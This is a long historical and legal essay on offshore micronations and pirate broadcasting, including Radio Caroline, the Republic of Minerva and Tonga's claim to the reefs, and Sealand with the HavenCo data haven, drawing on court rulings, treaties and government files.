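The decision was narrower than its result suggests. The government told the court that it did not want to claim more rights over its shelf than this case required, presumably because other countries could then claim as much off their own coasts. The judges expressly left open what would happen if a structure did not interfere with American rights over the shelf. They added that the United States "obviously" had an important interest in preventing a new sovereign nation so close to Florida. A floating platform that did not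 harm the seabed would have been a harder case, at least until the EEZ rules covered most such platforms.

### Cutting off the radio ships

In the mid-1960s, as many as eleven unauthorised stations were broadcasting off northern Europe, mostly from ships and mostly to Britain. The two most successful, Radio Caroline and Radio London, had more than eight million listeners, according to a 1966 survey that Caroline paid for. The Dutch Act did not apply to ships, and under the 1958 rules a warship could board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only for a few reasons, such as suspected piracy or slave trading, and broadcasting was not one of them. Radio Veronica, which began broadcasting to the Netherlands from a ship in 1960, lasted more than 14 years, while REM Island lasted less than five months.

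Robertson points out that Britain had another reason to avoid force: it was resisting Iceland's claim to wider fishing limits and did not want to set a precedent by extending its own authority past three miles. It did find a way to act against stations on fixed structures. Several occupied disused wartime forts in the Thames Estuary, and an attempt to close them in 1964 failed because the forts lay more than three miles from the baseline then in use. The government then redrew the baseline straight across the mouths of bays, as a 1958 convention allowed, which placed the forts inside British waters. Roy Bates, one of the broadcasters there, moved to a fort further out that later became Sealand.

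The ships had a different weakness: they needed fuel, food, fresh crews and above all advertisers, nearly all of which came from the countries they were broadcasting to. Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden were the first to exploit this. They passed almost identical laws, under which each country treated citizens of the other four as its own. The stations off Scandinavia eventually closed, although Radio Syd kept returning to the air even after a court sent its director to prison.

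The Council of Europe, the continent's human-rights and treaty organisation, opened a wider agreement for signature on 22 January 1965. It required each party to punish not only the broadcasters but anyone who knowingly

- supplied, maintained or repaired their equipment
- provided supplies
- transported people, equipment or goods
- ordered or produced material for broadcast, including advertisements
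- provided advertising services

Each state had to apply these rules to everyone on its territory and ships, and to its own citizens on the high seas in the circumstances the agreement set out. The agreement gave no state new power to board foreign ships. In Robertson's view, every government could have passed such a law alone, and the agreement mainly gave them the confidence to do it. The agreement also prevented a station from moving its supply base to the next country, if that country had also joined.

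Britain's Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act followed in August 1967. The Act made it a crime to supply, staff or advertise on the stations, and banned broadcasting from structures in territorial waters. Most of the British stations soon closed. Robertson credits the law, but he also argues that ordinary broadcasters could have put the pirates out of business in a few weeks by playing the same music. The BBC did change its programmes, which probably contributed to the closures.

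Radio Caroline kept broadcasting and moved its offices and supply base to Amsterdam, since the Netherlands had not yet passed a similar law against the ships. It mixed fake advertisements with real ones so that prosecutors could not tell who had paid. Companies whose advertisements aired denied buying them, as did their foreign parent companies.

On 1 September 1970, three illicit radio stations were still operating off the Dutch coast, according to CEPT, the association of European postal and telecommunications authorities. Governments had tried jamming broadcasts that year, but a ship could move and change frequency. CEPT concluded that technical measures would not be enough and called for more laws to cut off the stations' supplies.

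The Dutch eventually passed a law against offshore broadcasting, as Britain had in 1967. In *Public Prosecutor v KVD and LMT* (1976), a local court tried two people for providing services to Radio Caroline's ship, the Mi Amigo, while it was anchored outside national waters. Caroline was still broadcasting at the time. The ship sank in a storm in March 1980 (Robertson gives the year as 1979). The station returned on another ship in 1983 and continued until 1990.

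The laws against supplying the stations ended offshore radio as a large business in Britain within weeks, but they could not force a determined operator off the air. Radio Caroline, which had once rented offices in Mayfair, continued for another 23 years, with long interruptions, but it had less money and operated more secretively.

### An exception to the flag

UNCLOS gave states the power over foreign ships that they had lacked in the 1960s. Article 109 covers radio and television broadcasts to the general public from a ship or installation on the high seas that violate international regulations. Five kinds of state may prosecute the people involved: the ship's flag state, the state where an installation is registered, the broadcaster's own state, any state where people can receive the broadcasts, and any state whose authorised radio communications suffer interference. Any of these states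 may also arrest them or the ship on the high seas and seize the equipment. Article 58 extends the rule to the EEZ.

Under this rule, a British warship could board a Panamanian ship without Panama's permission if the ship was broadcasting pop music to Essex. Sweden, Poland, Italy and Yugoslavia would also have had this right under Article 109, because British pirate stations reportedly interfered with broadcasts there in the 1960s. The rule is still narrower than the law on piracy, which allows every state to act, but the difference may be small for a powerful transmitter.

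Governments had complained mostly about radio interference. Robertson doubts that this was their main concern, because many stations on land also broke the rules. In May 1967, 315 of Europe's 521 medium-wave stations were operating outside the agreed frequency plan. He thinks governments objected mainly because the offshore stations competed with state broadcasting monopolies. If he is right, states made an exception to one of the oldest rules of the sea to stop an activity that was mostly a commercial and political nuisance.

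The exception came too late for Caroline, whose last ship had stopped broadcasting before UNCLOS took effect. It also covers only broadcasts to the public, so a platform that sent data to individual customers would not fall under Article 109. If that platform were flying a foreign flag, a government that wanted to board it would need other grounds.

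## How did Tonga end the Republic of Minerva?

The builders on the Florida reefs lost in court because those reefs stood on the American continental shelf. In 1971 another group of Americans tried a similar project in the South Pacific, on two reefs hundreds of miles from any capital. These reefs rise from a platform more than 500 metres down. The 1958 convention gave coastal states the shelf only to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper where they could exploit it, so no government had an obvious claim to the seabed. The founders declared the Republic of Minerva in January 1972. Within five months the Kingdom of Tonga had claimed the reefs, on legal grounds not much better than the founders'.

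### The reefs and the castaways

North and South Minerva are rings of coral around lagoons, each about five kilometres across. Menefee's *Republics of the Reefs* puts them about 315 miles southwest of Tonga and 430 miles southeast of Fiji. It relies largely on an article Lawrence Horn published in an American law journal in 1973, while the founders were still making plans. According to Horn, most of North Minerva stays under at least six feet of water even at low tide, and the rest never rises more than two feet above the surface. South Minerva also emerges at low tide, but both reefs disappear at high tide.

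Tongans had a strong attachment to the Minerva reefs. *Lost Kingdom* (Field, 2024) recounts how the Tuaikaepau, a Tongan cutter bound for New Zealand, struck South Minerva on 7 July 1962. It carried 17 men, six of them boxers hoping for fights in New Zealand. They lived for 101 days in the capsized hull of a Japanese fishing vessel. Eventually the captain, Tevita Fifita, built a canoe from wreckage and sailed for Fiji with his son and the ship's carpenter. The canoe capsized on a reef off the island of Kadavu and the son drowned, but the other two reached help. A New Zealand flying boat then rescued the men still on South Minerva. Five of the 17 had died. Queen Sālote of Tonga wrote a song and dance about the wreck, which Tongans still performed decades later. In November 1966 Fifita went back and tied a Tongan flag to a buoy.

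### Oliver's plan

Michael Oliver, who led the Minerva project, was a Lithuanian Jew who had survived Nazi concentration camps. His parents and four siblings were murdered. He emigrated to the United States in 1947 and grew rich in Nevada by dealing in land and in gold and silver coins. He saw the riots and protests of the 1960s as signs that totalitarianism was returning, according to *The Brief Life and Watery Death of a ’70s Libertarian Micronation* (Craib, 2022), an extract from *Adventure Capitalism*.

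In 1968 Oliver published *A New Constitution for a New Country*, which proposed a state limited to protecting people from force and fraud. The book sold out quickly and brought him wealthy backers, including the fund manager John Templeton and the Kansas wheat magnate Willard Garvey. They helped pay for the search for a site through the Ocean Life Research Foundation.

Between 1968 and 1971 Oliver and his associates visited eight territories, including the Bahamas, Suriname and the New Hebrides. They could buy land easily enough, but no government would sell them sovereignty. They then considered Conway Reef, near Fiji, but turned to Minerva when they learned that an Australian consortium wanted to put a casino on Conway Reef.

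The founders planned to build an island of 400 acres and eventually expand to 2,500 acres on the two reefs. The land would stand eight to ten feet above high tide, with a sea wall and topsoil from Fiji. There would be no income tax, welfare or tariffs. Each person would pay a voluntary premium of $50 to $100 a year or lose some court services. The founders hoped to earn money from offshore finance, a shipping register, tourism, light industry and possibly a munitions plant. Most citizens would carry a Minervan passport but live elsewhere. Labourers from Tonga and Fiji, who would not be citizens, would make up most of the resident population.

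The founders' plan was never realistic. Craib reports that the country was to house 30,000 settlers, who would pay for three-acre plots, but the 2,000 acres set aside for housing would have held fewer than 700 such plots. An engineering study that the founders commissioned in New Zealand estimated that building on piers would cost $65,000 an acre, or more than $160 million for the whole plan. By October 1972 the founders said they had spent upwards of $200,000, enough to build about three acres at that price.

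### Turning a reef into territory

The founders relied on an old rule that the first to occupy land belonging to nobody (*terra nullius*) can acquire title to it. A reef that floods twice a day hardly counts as land, so they first had to raise part of it permanently above high tide and then show that they occupied it. After that, they could proclaim a government, claim the surrounding sea and ask other states for recognition.

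In August 1971 a party sailed from Fiji in a chartered 54-foot boat and built two mounds of coral, which they covered with seven layers of chicken wire and reinforced concrete. They topped the mounds with markers 26 feet high, with beacons, radar reflectors and a blue flag with a gold torch on it. An Auckland lawyer sent the position of the lights to the New Zealand naval authorities, partly for the safety of shipping and partly as evidence of occupation.

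The founders then declared sovereignty on 19 January 1972. They asserted that the reefs now stood permanently above high tide and claimed a 12-mile territorial sea. The provisional president, Morris Davis, was an engineer who ran the republic from his living room in Gustine, California. The founders wrote to about a hundred governments asking for recognition. Menefee lists one recognition, from the Sultanate of Occussi-Ambeno on the island of Timor, but History News Network's *The Libertarian Dream Was Tried Here* identifies that sultanate as the invention of a New Zealand anarchist.

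The plan had three weaknesses. The "land" was two lumps of concrete. International lawyers generally treat occupation as something a state does, but the founders were private people who needed the territory to become a state. The founders also left nobody on the reefs, and Thomas Taylor, who worked for the republic for a time, later argued that Oliver's side had abandoned its claim by failing to occupy them continuously.

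### Tonga's response

When King Tāufaʻāhau Tupou IV of Tonga heard of the project, he at first denied having any claim to the reefs, according to Horn, but refused to recognise anyone else's. In February 1972 his government placed boxes of emergency supplies there for shipwrecked sailors.

On 24 February the leaders of Fiji, Tonga, Nauru, Western Samoa and the Cook Islands raised Minerva at a meeting with Australia and New Zealand. Kamisese Mara, Fiji's prime minister, called it a dangerous precedent and asked what would stop such people from doing the same in Fiji. Tonga's prime minister, Prince Tu'ipelehake, complained of "people setting up empires on our doorstep", but could not say whether Captain Fifita's flag of 1966 had any legal effect.

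The founders still hoped to start dredging in April. The Press' *Reefs study complete* (1972) reported that cyclones had delayed the dredges, which were to reclaim at least 13 acres. The founders reportedly offered the king an airline, a shipyard, a small television station and cash if he gave up any claim.

In late May the king sailed to the reefs himself. *Tongan King's secret midnight mission*, Sanft's news agency report sent from the Tongan capital on 30 June, is the fullest contemporary account of what followed. Three days after the king made his intentions public, men left with materials to build a concrete platform on each reef. The king had taken international legal advice and, according to Sanft, wanted land above high water because a claim required it.

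On 15 June 1972, the king of Tonga proclaimed that the two new islands, Teleki Tokelau and Teleki Tonga, and everything within 12 miles of them were part of his kingdom. Parliament passed an act for the takeover the same day. Horn reports that the king was still promising a proclamation four days later, but the text in the Tonga Government Gazette's *Proclamation* (1972) is dated 15 June.

Davis was arriving in Tonga at the time with his engineers' study and a film about a future city in the North Sea. The king would not see him. Officials told him that Tonga would remove anyone who landed on the reefs and try them for trespass, and that it would go to any lengths "short of war". Davis told reporters that the reefs belonged to Caribbean Pacific Enterprises, a Nevada corporation, even though he was president of a republic that claimed sovereignty over them.

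The king left again at midnight on 24 June, and on 26 June he raised the Tongan flag on both reefs.

### Convicts, a brass band and a royal yacht

The popular version of the story is partly true. In it, the king opened his only jail, sailed to Minerva on the royal yacht with an army of convicts and a four-piece brass band, and conquered the republic. Craib, a historian, gives much the same account, and History News Network adds that it happened on 21 June with five convicts.

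Tonga did send convicts to the reefs, but as builders. Sanft reported a working party of 100 men, "mainly prison labour", under the minister of police. *Royal amnesty* (The Press, 1972) reports that the king granted an amnesty that September to 13 prisoners who had worked on the reefs. Horn writes that convicts tore down the Minervan flag during the May voyage, with some troops present. A Minervan quoted in *30 years ago*, a magazine column of extracts from the period, admitted that the group had no one on the reef when the king came, so the Tongans had nobody to fight.

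The evidence also supports the reports of a band. Reason's *Trends* (1972), a column that sympathised with the Minervans, mentioned it within months, and Waqanivala's *The Spirit of Minerva* places it on the June voyage with soldiers and reporters. The number of players is less certain.

The "royal yacht" that carried the king in June was an inter-island ferry, the Olovaha, though Horn puts him on a royal yacht in May. According to Sanft, the passengers in June were members of parliament and about 100 guests. An American magazine writer later described about 100 convict labourers sailing with the king that month, and may have confused the guests with the earlier working party.

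A prisoner did die during the building work, and another was awaiting trial over the death. History News Network says the dead man was buried on the reef after the flag-raising, but Sanft reported that the Tongans had brought his body home.

### A doubtful claim

Writers on the dispute often begin Tonga's case with King George Tupou I's proclamation of 1887, but the boundaries it set exclude the Minerva Reefs. It defined the kingdom as all islands, reefs and waters between 15 and 23.5 degrees south and between 173 and 177 degrees west. The reefs lie near 179 degrees west, about 200 kilometres outside the western limit, and slightly too far south. The stated purpose of the *Royal Proclamation*, in the Tonga Government Gazette, was to "limit and define" the kingdom, so if the document is relevant, it weakens Tonga's claim. The Pacific Institute of Public Policy's *Pushing the boundaries* (2014)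 presents it alongside the proclamation of 1972, and Waqanivala treats the second as a return to the first. But the 1972 proclamation did not mention the earlier one, and the king at the time conceded that the reefs lay outside Tongan territorial waters.

He relied instead on long use, for which he had better evidence. Tongans had fished for lobster on the reefs for generations, and some had died there. But fishing there did not show that Tonga had governed the reefs, and Field notes that people from Ono-i-Lau, in Fiji, fished them too. The claim was weaker still because Fifita had planted his flag as a private sailor and the king had at first said he had no claim.

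Tonga's only remaining basis for a claim was its new platforms, which raised the same legal problem as the Minervans' construction. In 1972 the International Court of Justice had not yet ruled out claims to low-tide elevations far from shore, but the 1958 convention on the territorial sea already defined an island as naturally formed. Tonga's platforms therefore added nothing to its claim unless concrete on a reef could create territory, in which case the Minervans had the earlier claim by about ten months.

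### Why the neighbours' support was enough

In 1972 the South Pacific Forum, a group of the region's independent governments, agreed on a statement that recognised Tonga's "historical association" with the reefs, welcomed its continued interest in them and ruled out recognising any other claim, naming the Ocean Life Research Foundation. Song (2019), in *The Curious History of the Minerva Reefs*, likewise finds that Fiji and the Forum accepted Tonga as the only possible owner. Popular accounts date the statement to the Forum's meeting in Suva that September, but Menefee quotes a 1983 letter in which an Australian diplomat dated the wording to February, before Tonga had claimed the reefs. The diplomat added that the Forum had not recognised Tongan sovereignty.

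This careful formula was enough because nobody with standing would challenge Tonga's weak title, though a court might well have found that nobody owned the reefs. Fiji, the natural challenger, told the Forum that if any country had a claim, it was Tonga. The Minervans could not sue in the International Court of Justice, which hears only disputes between states, and no state would take up their case. A trade newsletter of April 1972 reported the American position as "we have no position".

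Tonga's neighbours had their own reasons to help. Craib argues that they feared success at Minerva would encourage private claims to dozens of other reefs and seamounts, at a time when newly independent island states were trying to secure rights over their surrounding waters. History News Network says that Australia pressed Tonga to act. Horn gives nearly the opposite account, in which the king acted because other governments were doing nothing. Both accounts could be true at different moments, but Horn was writing at the time.

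The support was diplomatic rather than practical. The Minervans depended on the region for boats, dredges, engineers, soil and labour. The region's governments could have cut off these supplies and services, as European governments did with the radio ships. New Zealand apparently did not. In October 1972 the founders were still fitting out a ship there and insisting that Tonga's action changed nothing.

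The founders never settled the reefs. On 26 February 1973 Oliver's side dismissed Davis, accusing him of running a dictatorship and making secret associations. By then the republic had a chief military adviser who had reportedly been a mercenary. Taylor proposed a rival scheme in which volunteers would build a shelter, a dock and an airstrip, and earn a share of "land" for every 90 days on the reef. Within a year the project had collapsed. Tonga had made settlement more dangerous and recognition very unlikely, but the founders' quarrels and lack of money also contributed substantially to the collapse.

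### Davis returns, and Fiji changes its mind

Davis tried again in 1982 with another group of Americans. They stayed for about three weeks before Tongan troops forced them off, according to The Fiji Times' *Fact File*, which records no later attempt to claim the reefs. This time people had lived there, and Tonga carried out the threat it had made ten years earlier.

Fiji posed the more serious challenge. In 1972 the reefs seemed to offer only 12 miles of surrounding sea and some lobster, but when 200-mile zones were introduced later in the decade, ownership of the reefs could affect a much larger area. Waqanivala cites one calculation that Tonga would gain about 194,000 square kilometres of sea and Fiji would lose 64,000 if Tonga's two artificial islands counted in drawing boundaries.

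In November 2005 Fiji complained to the International Seabed Authority, which reached no conclusion, according to Kaniva Tonga, a Tongan news site. Fijian patrol boats chased yachts away in 2009. Fijian sailors later destroyed Tongan navigation beacons on the reefs and withdrew when Tongan ships arrived. Conan's *South China Sea Ruling Could Affect Atoll with Strange History* reports that they destroyed beacons twice, most recently in 2011.

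In May 2011 a Tongan naval vessel also picked up Tevita Mara at Minerva. Mara was a Fijian officer fleeing sedition charges, and a son of the prime minister who had backed Tonga in 1972. Fiji demanded him back, but Tonga kept him. According to a statement of Tonga's position from that period, carried by Pacific Media Watch, the Forum had recognised Tonga's title in 1972 without protest from Fiji. That claim is stronger than the Forum's wording supports.

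The two countries have not settled the matter, although Tonga acts as the owner. Kaniva Tonga has since reported that a Tongan patrol boat was waiting at the reef for an American yacht that Tonga had barred from its waters.

The law has since become less favourable to both countries' claims. Conan points out that under the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, the reefs would have no exclusive economic zone and perhaps no territorial sea. Ownership of the surrounding waters would then depend on whose zone they fall in, measured from real islands. New Zealand's marine research institute told Waqanivala that the reefs are 171 nautical miles from Fiji and 189 from Tonga, and 11.5 miles on the Fijian side of the median line. By that measure Fiji has the better case today, though the two governments could agree on a different boundary. Either way, anyone building a new Minerva would need permission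 from one of them.

### Abaco and Espiritu Santo

Oliver gave up on reefs and turned to inhabited islands, which had the natural land and permanent population that Minerva lacked, but also had governments.

Oliver's first attempt was on Abaco, in the Bahamas, which became independent from Britain in 1973. Some Abaconians had petitioned to remain British, and a separatist movement followed. Oliver raised money for it and prepared a constitution. John Beasant's book on the later Santo rebellion, quoted by Menefee, describes a plan for a small paramilitary force under Mitchell Werbell, an American arms dealer who trained mercenaries, with independence set for 1 January 1975. Beasant calls the independence party artificial, which understates the earlier local discontent. The plan collapsed without the Bahamas having to send troops, when a US Senate inquiry began to look into Werbell's sales of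 gun silencers, and Werbell, Oliver's financiers and the Abaco movement fought over control.

In 1975 Oliver and other American libertarians set up the Phoenix Foundation to try to create new countries. It backed Nagriamel, a movement led by Jimmy Stevens on Espiritu Santo, the largest island of the New Hebrides, which Britain and France governed jointly. Nagriamel was a strange partner for American investors because it had begun in the 1960s as a campaign over land that foreigners had taken. At the end of May 1980, two months before the colony was due to become independent as Vanuatu, Stevens's followers seized the island's main town and proclaimed the Republic of Vemerana.

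British and French troops landed but did not put down the revolt. After independence on 30 July, Vanuatu's prime minister, Walter Lini, asked Papua New Guinea for help. Its soldiers arrived in August with Australian logistical support and ended the rebellion within weeks. One of Stevens's sons died at a roadblock. A court sentenced Stevens to more than 14 years in prison but could not try his American backers.

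## Why was Sealand left standing, and what did that gain it?

Tonga, Italy and the United States each stopped an attempt to found a country at sea, but Britain left Sealand standing. Roy Bates declared the principality on a wartime fort off Suffolk in 1967, and it is still there nearly 60 years later. Sealand is the strongest evidence that a private group can outlast a government's objections, but it survived largely because Bates threatened nothing that Britain cared about. The one company that seriously tried to build a business on Sealand's independence failed within a few years.

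### How Bates took the fort

The fort, Roughs Tower, is a 120-by-50-foot deck on two hollow concrete towers, about seven miles off Felixstowe. Britain put it there in 1942 to shoot at German aircraft and abandoned it in 1948. Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012) reconstructs what followed, partly from unsealed British government files.

Bates's pirate station, Radio Essex, was on a fort inside British waters, and a court fined him £100 in November 1966. On Christmas Day he closed it and moved to Roughs Tower, beyond the three-mile limit. He left four men there with food for three days, and a lifeboat rescued them after 17 days.

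Radio Caroline then moved in, and Bates agreed to share the fort. In April 1967, when an injured Caroline man and his colleague went ashore, Bates's people refused to let their replacements aboard. They drove off two boarding parties with petrol bombs and an air rifle. One attacker hung from a ladder for three hours until the lifeboat came.

### What officials considered

The Postmaster General, the minister responsible for the airwaves, wanted the fort destroyed at once. He feared that a station with foreign staff and supplies could operate there despite the new law against offshore broadcasting. The prime minister agreed, provided that every department concerned did too. The Foreign Office said the fort presumably could not be destroyed with people on it. The Ministry of Defence was willing to make it uninhabitable, but only if the civil authorities first removed the occupants, and nobody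 was sure they had the power to.

In August 1967, under a plan called Operation Callow, the government tried to pay Bates to leave so that Royal Marines could occupy the empty fort and the Ministry could demolish it. Officials offered £5,000, and he asked for £90,000. Newspapers then discovered that the marines were standing by, and the government called off the plan to avoid bad publicity, according to Hobbs and Williams. That same month army engineers blew up Sunk Head, another wartime naval fort, which was empty, so demolition was evidently practical and the difficulty at Roughs Tower was that Bates occupied it.

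Officials looked for gentler measures and considered seizing Bates's supply boat or prosecuting him for keeping his 14-year-old son Michael out of school. They rejected the idea of extending British waters to take in the fort, which one official thought would be "a ponderous move, inviting ridicule". The government's law officers advised that English criminal law applied to British citizens on the fort, but that a civil claim for possession would probably fail. Another official pointed out that even if a court ordered Bates to leave, the order would go to a county sheriff, and the fort was not in any county.

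Bates declared independence on 2 September, after his wife Joan and some friends came up with the idea in a pub. The Ministry of Defence called the declaration ludicrous and said he was trespassing. The declaration changed little in practice, since officials had already been trying to get rid of him for months. Customs officers later held his boat because it lacked a certificate of seaworthiness, but relented after the Bateses told reporters that their children were marooned. A former associate, David Belasco, offered to obtain the fort and hand it over to the Ministry. Hobbs and Williams report that the Ministry lost interest when it learned that Belasco wanted the navy to blow up the fort as the finale to a book he was writing.

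### The ruling of 1968

On 6 May 1968 Michael Bates fired a pistol across the bow of a ship whose crew was working on a nearby buoy. Prosecutors charged him and his father, Roy, with firearms offences the next time Roy came ashore. The government could have seized the fort while Roy was in court, but decided that this "smacked of sharp practice".

In October Mr Justice Chapman held that the court had no jurisdiction. He considered two possible grounds for it:

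- Admiralty jurisdiction covered British ships, and foreign ships within three miles of the coast. The prosecution accepted that the fort was not a ship and that it lay outside the limit.
- Parliament could make laws for British subjects anywhere in the world, and had done so for murder, bigamy and treason. But the judge read the Firearms Act as applying only within the country's ordinary territorial limits.

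As Grimmelmann explains, this ruling decided only how far one Act of Parliament reached, and the judge said that Parliament could have made it reach further. On the judge's reasoning, a British subject who committed murder on the fort could still have faced trial in England. Sealand's supporters have nonetheless often presented the ruling as proof of independence.

The law officers drafted a bill to let the government recover offshore structures it had built. Officials meeting at the Cabinet Office on 5 November 1968 decided to leave Bates alone instead. The minutes describe his presence as undesirable, mainly because of the shooting, but note that he was doing no actual harm and that the Ministry of Defence did not need the fort. The officials saw nothing in the case that justified "the use of force or the passage of special legislation". They also thought that more prosecutions would improve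 his local reputation as a colourful adventurer.

The Dutch government had faced a working television station on REM Island, with a crew who did not resist. Bates had no station on the air, and the marines might have had to storm an armed family's home to remove him. Force would have been riskier than in the Dutch case and achieved less. Bates could stay as long as he did nothing that made him worth removing, but Britain did not rule out force. For two years it put armed guards on lighthouse-service ships passing the fort, and in 1983 the Ministry of Defence was still planning for a possible military reoccupation.

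### A German court and a German prisoner

In the 1970s Bates took on German partners, who asked many embassies to recognize Sealand or to issue visas in their Sealand passports. One of them, Alexander Achenbach, asked the city of Aachen to end his German citizenship, saying he was now a citizen of Sealand. The city refused, and on 3 May 1978 the Administrative Court of Cologne ruled against him because Sealand was not a state.

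The court held that a man-made platform is not part of the earth's surface and so cannot be a state's territory. It also found that Sealand's 106 citizens did not share a common life, and that its government provided none of the education or welfare that people need from a state. Grimmelmann finds some of this strained, because people had lived on the platform for years and a state that offered only police and courts would fail the court's test of government. But Sealand would struggle to pass even an easier test, because the fort nearly always had four or fewer residents, not the 30 to 40 the court accepted.

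Achenbach then tried to take over the fort. In August 1978 he invited Roy and Joan Bates to Austria for a business meeting. While they were away, Achenbach's lawyer, Gernot Pütz, landed on Sealand by helicopter with several men and a forged telegram, and locked Michael in a room. Five days later Roy arrived by helicopter at dawn and retook the fort. He soon released two Dutch captives. Pütz held a Sealand passport, so Roy considered executing him for treason, but instead fined him 75,000 marks and kept him prisoner.

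The German embassy sent the head of its legal department to the fort, where he found Pütz in good health. Pütz went free on 28 September, after about six weeks. Sealand's supporters say Germany recognised the principality by sending a diplomat. But Germany also complained to London that British citizens were committing "in a way an act of piracy", which it would hardly have said of another state's official act. Grimmelmann compares such arguments to a "gotcha", since they would bind a government to a position it never meant to take.

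Britain replied that the fort was outside its jurisdiction. Foreign Office officials were embarrassed to be powerless within sight of their own coast, according to *Darkest hour for 'smallest state'*, a news story about the affair. The German embassy eventually concluded that the affair was a publicity stunt, and the following January Pütz was acting as the Bates family's lawyer. If his captivity was real, though, no court had been able to help him.

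### What toleration was worth

The Bates family gained something from being outside British waters. In 1984 an official confirmed that Michael did not have to pay social security contributions for the time he lived on the fort. The family also sold stamps and coins, and later titles of nobility at £29.99 plus postage. Roy claimed to have spent far more on Sealand than these sales were likely to bring in.

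He did not have these privileges ashore. In 1978 Post Office investigators traced an unlicensed radio link between the fort and his flat in Southend, raided the flat and took the equipment. He pleaded guilty and paid a £250 fine.

Sealand's flag didn't protect ships either. In 1988 Allan Weiner, an American pirate broadcaster, registered a ship called the Sarah with Sealand and had it towed to a position off Long Island. The US government served a restraining order within three days of the first broadcast. Weiner had also registered the ship in Maine, which was enough for a court to treat it as American.

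On 1 October 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea from three miles to 12, which put the fort inside British waters. Sealand responded that it was already a sovereign state and claimed 12 miles of its own. This argument depends on Sealand having become a state before 1987, and even then the law of the sea gives an artificial structure no territorial waters. Britain has since maintained that the fort is under its jurisdiction, although its departments have been less clear about which of them is responsible. In 1997 the Treasury described the fort as "a portable chattel which happens to be resting on the seabed".

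In 1990 someone on Sealand fired rifle shots to warn off a naval supply vessel. The police investigated, but Grimmelmann could find no clear record of the outcome. Britain again left the family in place.

### HavenCo's plan

In 2000 the company HavenCo began renting out server space at Sealand. Its founders wanted a data haven, a place with good computers and permissive laws where customers could keep material that was illegal or unwelcome elsewhere. This is the closest historical case to a computing platform that claims independence.

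Two American programmers, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, had met in 1998 on the Caribbean island of Anguilla, where Hastings was running a similar business. He had become disillusioned with the island because pornography and gambling were illegal there and a court could close a company. The two men considered building their own land on an underwater bank off San Diego before they settled on Sealand, whose ruling family welcomed them. HavenCo attracted experienced internet investors and a cover story in Wired magazine.

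HavenCo's rules banned spam, hacking and child pornography, and little else. If anyone attacked the fort, the staff would switch off the servers, destroy them if necessary and refund the customers. The business plan also had a fallback, in which HavenCo would accept British law and operate as an ordinary British hosting company.

In 2003, after leaving the company, Lackey told the hacker conference Defcon how far it had fallen short.

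| | What HavenCo planned or advertised | What it had |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Up to $65 million by the end of the third year | Enough to cover its cash costs, but not its debts |
| People | 19 employees within a year, with four armed guards always on duty | Usually one or two people on the fort |
| Server rooms | Rooms full of nitrogen, which people could enter only with scuba gear | No nitrogen, and a supposed server tower that never filled up |
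| Network | Very fast links to several countries, with satellite as a backup | A late cable link to England, then a satellite link about as fast as a good home connection |
| Customers | Companies that wanted to keep records away from the courts | About ten customers, mostly gambling sites |

HavenCo lost its cable connection when the provider went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, and it was offline for two months. Attackers could knock out the remaining connection for days by flooding it with traffic. Lackey estimated that HavenCo's hosting cost ten times as much as the equivalent on land.

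### The quarrel with the Bates family

HavenCo had agreed to pay Sealand large sums on a fixed schedule, on the assumption that it would soon be very profitable. It was not, but the two sides relied on an informal understanding until late 2001. Then a new adviser to the family began, by Lackey's account, to interfere in technical decisions. The adviser also worried that HavenCo was harming Sealand's chances of recognition. Lackey started adding services without telling the family.

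In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed to stream films from Sealand. He would buy the DVDs legally and show each copy to one customer at a time. American courts had already rejected a similar business model for music. The family refused because they feared that the United States would pressure Britain, which would then pressure them. Lackey later complained, "We had more restrictions placed on us than a U.S. ISP" (internet service provider).

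That November Sealand agreed to take over HavenCo, repay its debts and keep Lackey on as a reseller. Lackey said the family broke the deal within days, shut him out and kept his personal computers. He said he was still owed $220,000 and that Sealand had in effect nationalised the company. Michael Bates disputes this account. He says he too put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo and got almost nothing back.

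The company continued under the family's control, with new rules against copyright infringement and against pornography that was illegal in the European Union. Its website went offline in 2008.

### Did HavenCo have too little law?

Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo "failed not from too much law, but too little", whereas many writers on internet law had treated it as a simple rebellion that governments defeated. HavenCo wanted to help customers escape national laws, but it needed international law to protect Sealand from other states, and Sealand's own law to protect HavenCo from the Bates family. He thinks it had no good reason to expect either protection, because law depends on the people and institutions that uphold it. In a 2011 blog post about the research, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, he wrote that HavenCo's model took law "a bit too much for granted".

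The events support him most clearly on Sealand's own law. Sealand was a monarchy whose ruler made the laws and the final decision in disputes. Lackey could have sued in another country, but a foreign court that accepted the case might well have ruled that Sealand was not sovereign. He would then have destroyed the company's selling point to get his money back. The evidence for how badly the family behaved comes mainly from Lackey, but even in Michael Bates's account, no independent court could settle the dispute.

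No government moved against HavenCo, so international law was never tested. Grimmelmann doubts that any state would have defended Sealand if Britain had acted, and adds that a state strong enough to do so would have been a better place for the servers. Sealand counted on British protection. Its head of security said in 2001 that Britain would not allow a foreign power to take the fort. When the fort caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter flew the only man aboard to hospital, and the rescue services did not charge for putting the fire out.

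Grimmelmann's slogan explains the shortage of customers less well, because customers faced plenty of law elsewhere and Sealand could not remove it. A company that kept its records on Sealand still had offices and staff in other places, and a court could order it to produce the records or punish it for refusing. Gambling firms had to set up companies in the countries where they took payments, and then usually rented servers there too. One HavenCo customer sold unauthorised accelerators for IBM computers and later settled a lawsuit with IBM. Criminals could use stolen credit cards to rent servers on land, and people who wanted to share films illegally could do it from home for free. A fairer ruler would have protected Lackey's investment, but would not have made the hosting cheaper or the connection faster.

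The dispute over Tan's films points to a more basic conflict between HavenCo and its hosts. Bates had kept the fort since 1968 by not giving Britain a strong reason to remove him. HavenCo's business was to host material that governments wanted to suppress, so the more it succeeded, the more it would have endangered the family. The Bateses therefore had good reason to censor their own data haven, and did so before any government asked.

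### Sealand today

*Principality of Sealand* (Shvangiradze, 2024) describes Sealand as a self-proclaimed nation of a few people, with its own passports, stamps and currency. No state recognises it. People have occupied the fort for most of the time since 1967, far longer than any other venture of its kind has lasted at sea.

Sealand's legal position is worse now than when Bates arrived. He won in court in 1968 because the judge ruled that the Firearms Act applied only within British territorial waters, and the fort was outside them. It has been inside them since 1987, so the same defence would probably fail today. Britain could now also remove the occupants under its ordinary powers, without the special legislation that officials in 1968 thought was not worth the trouble.

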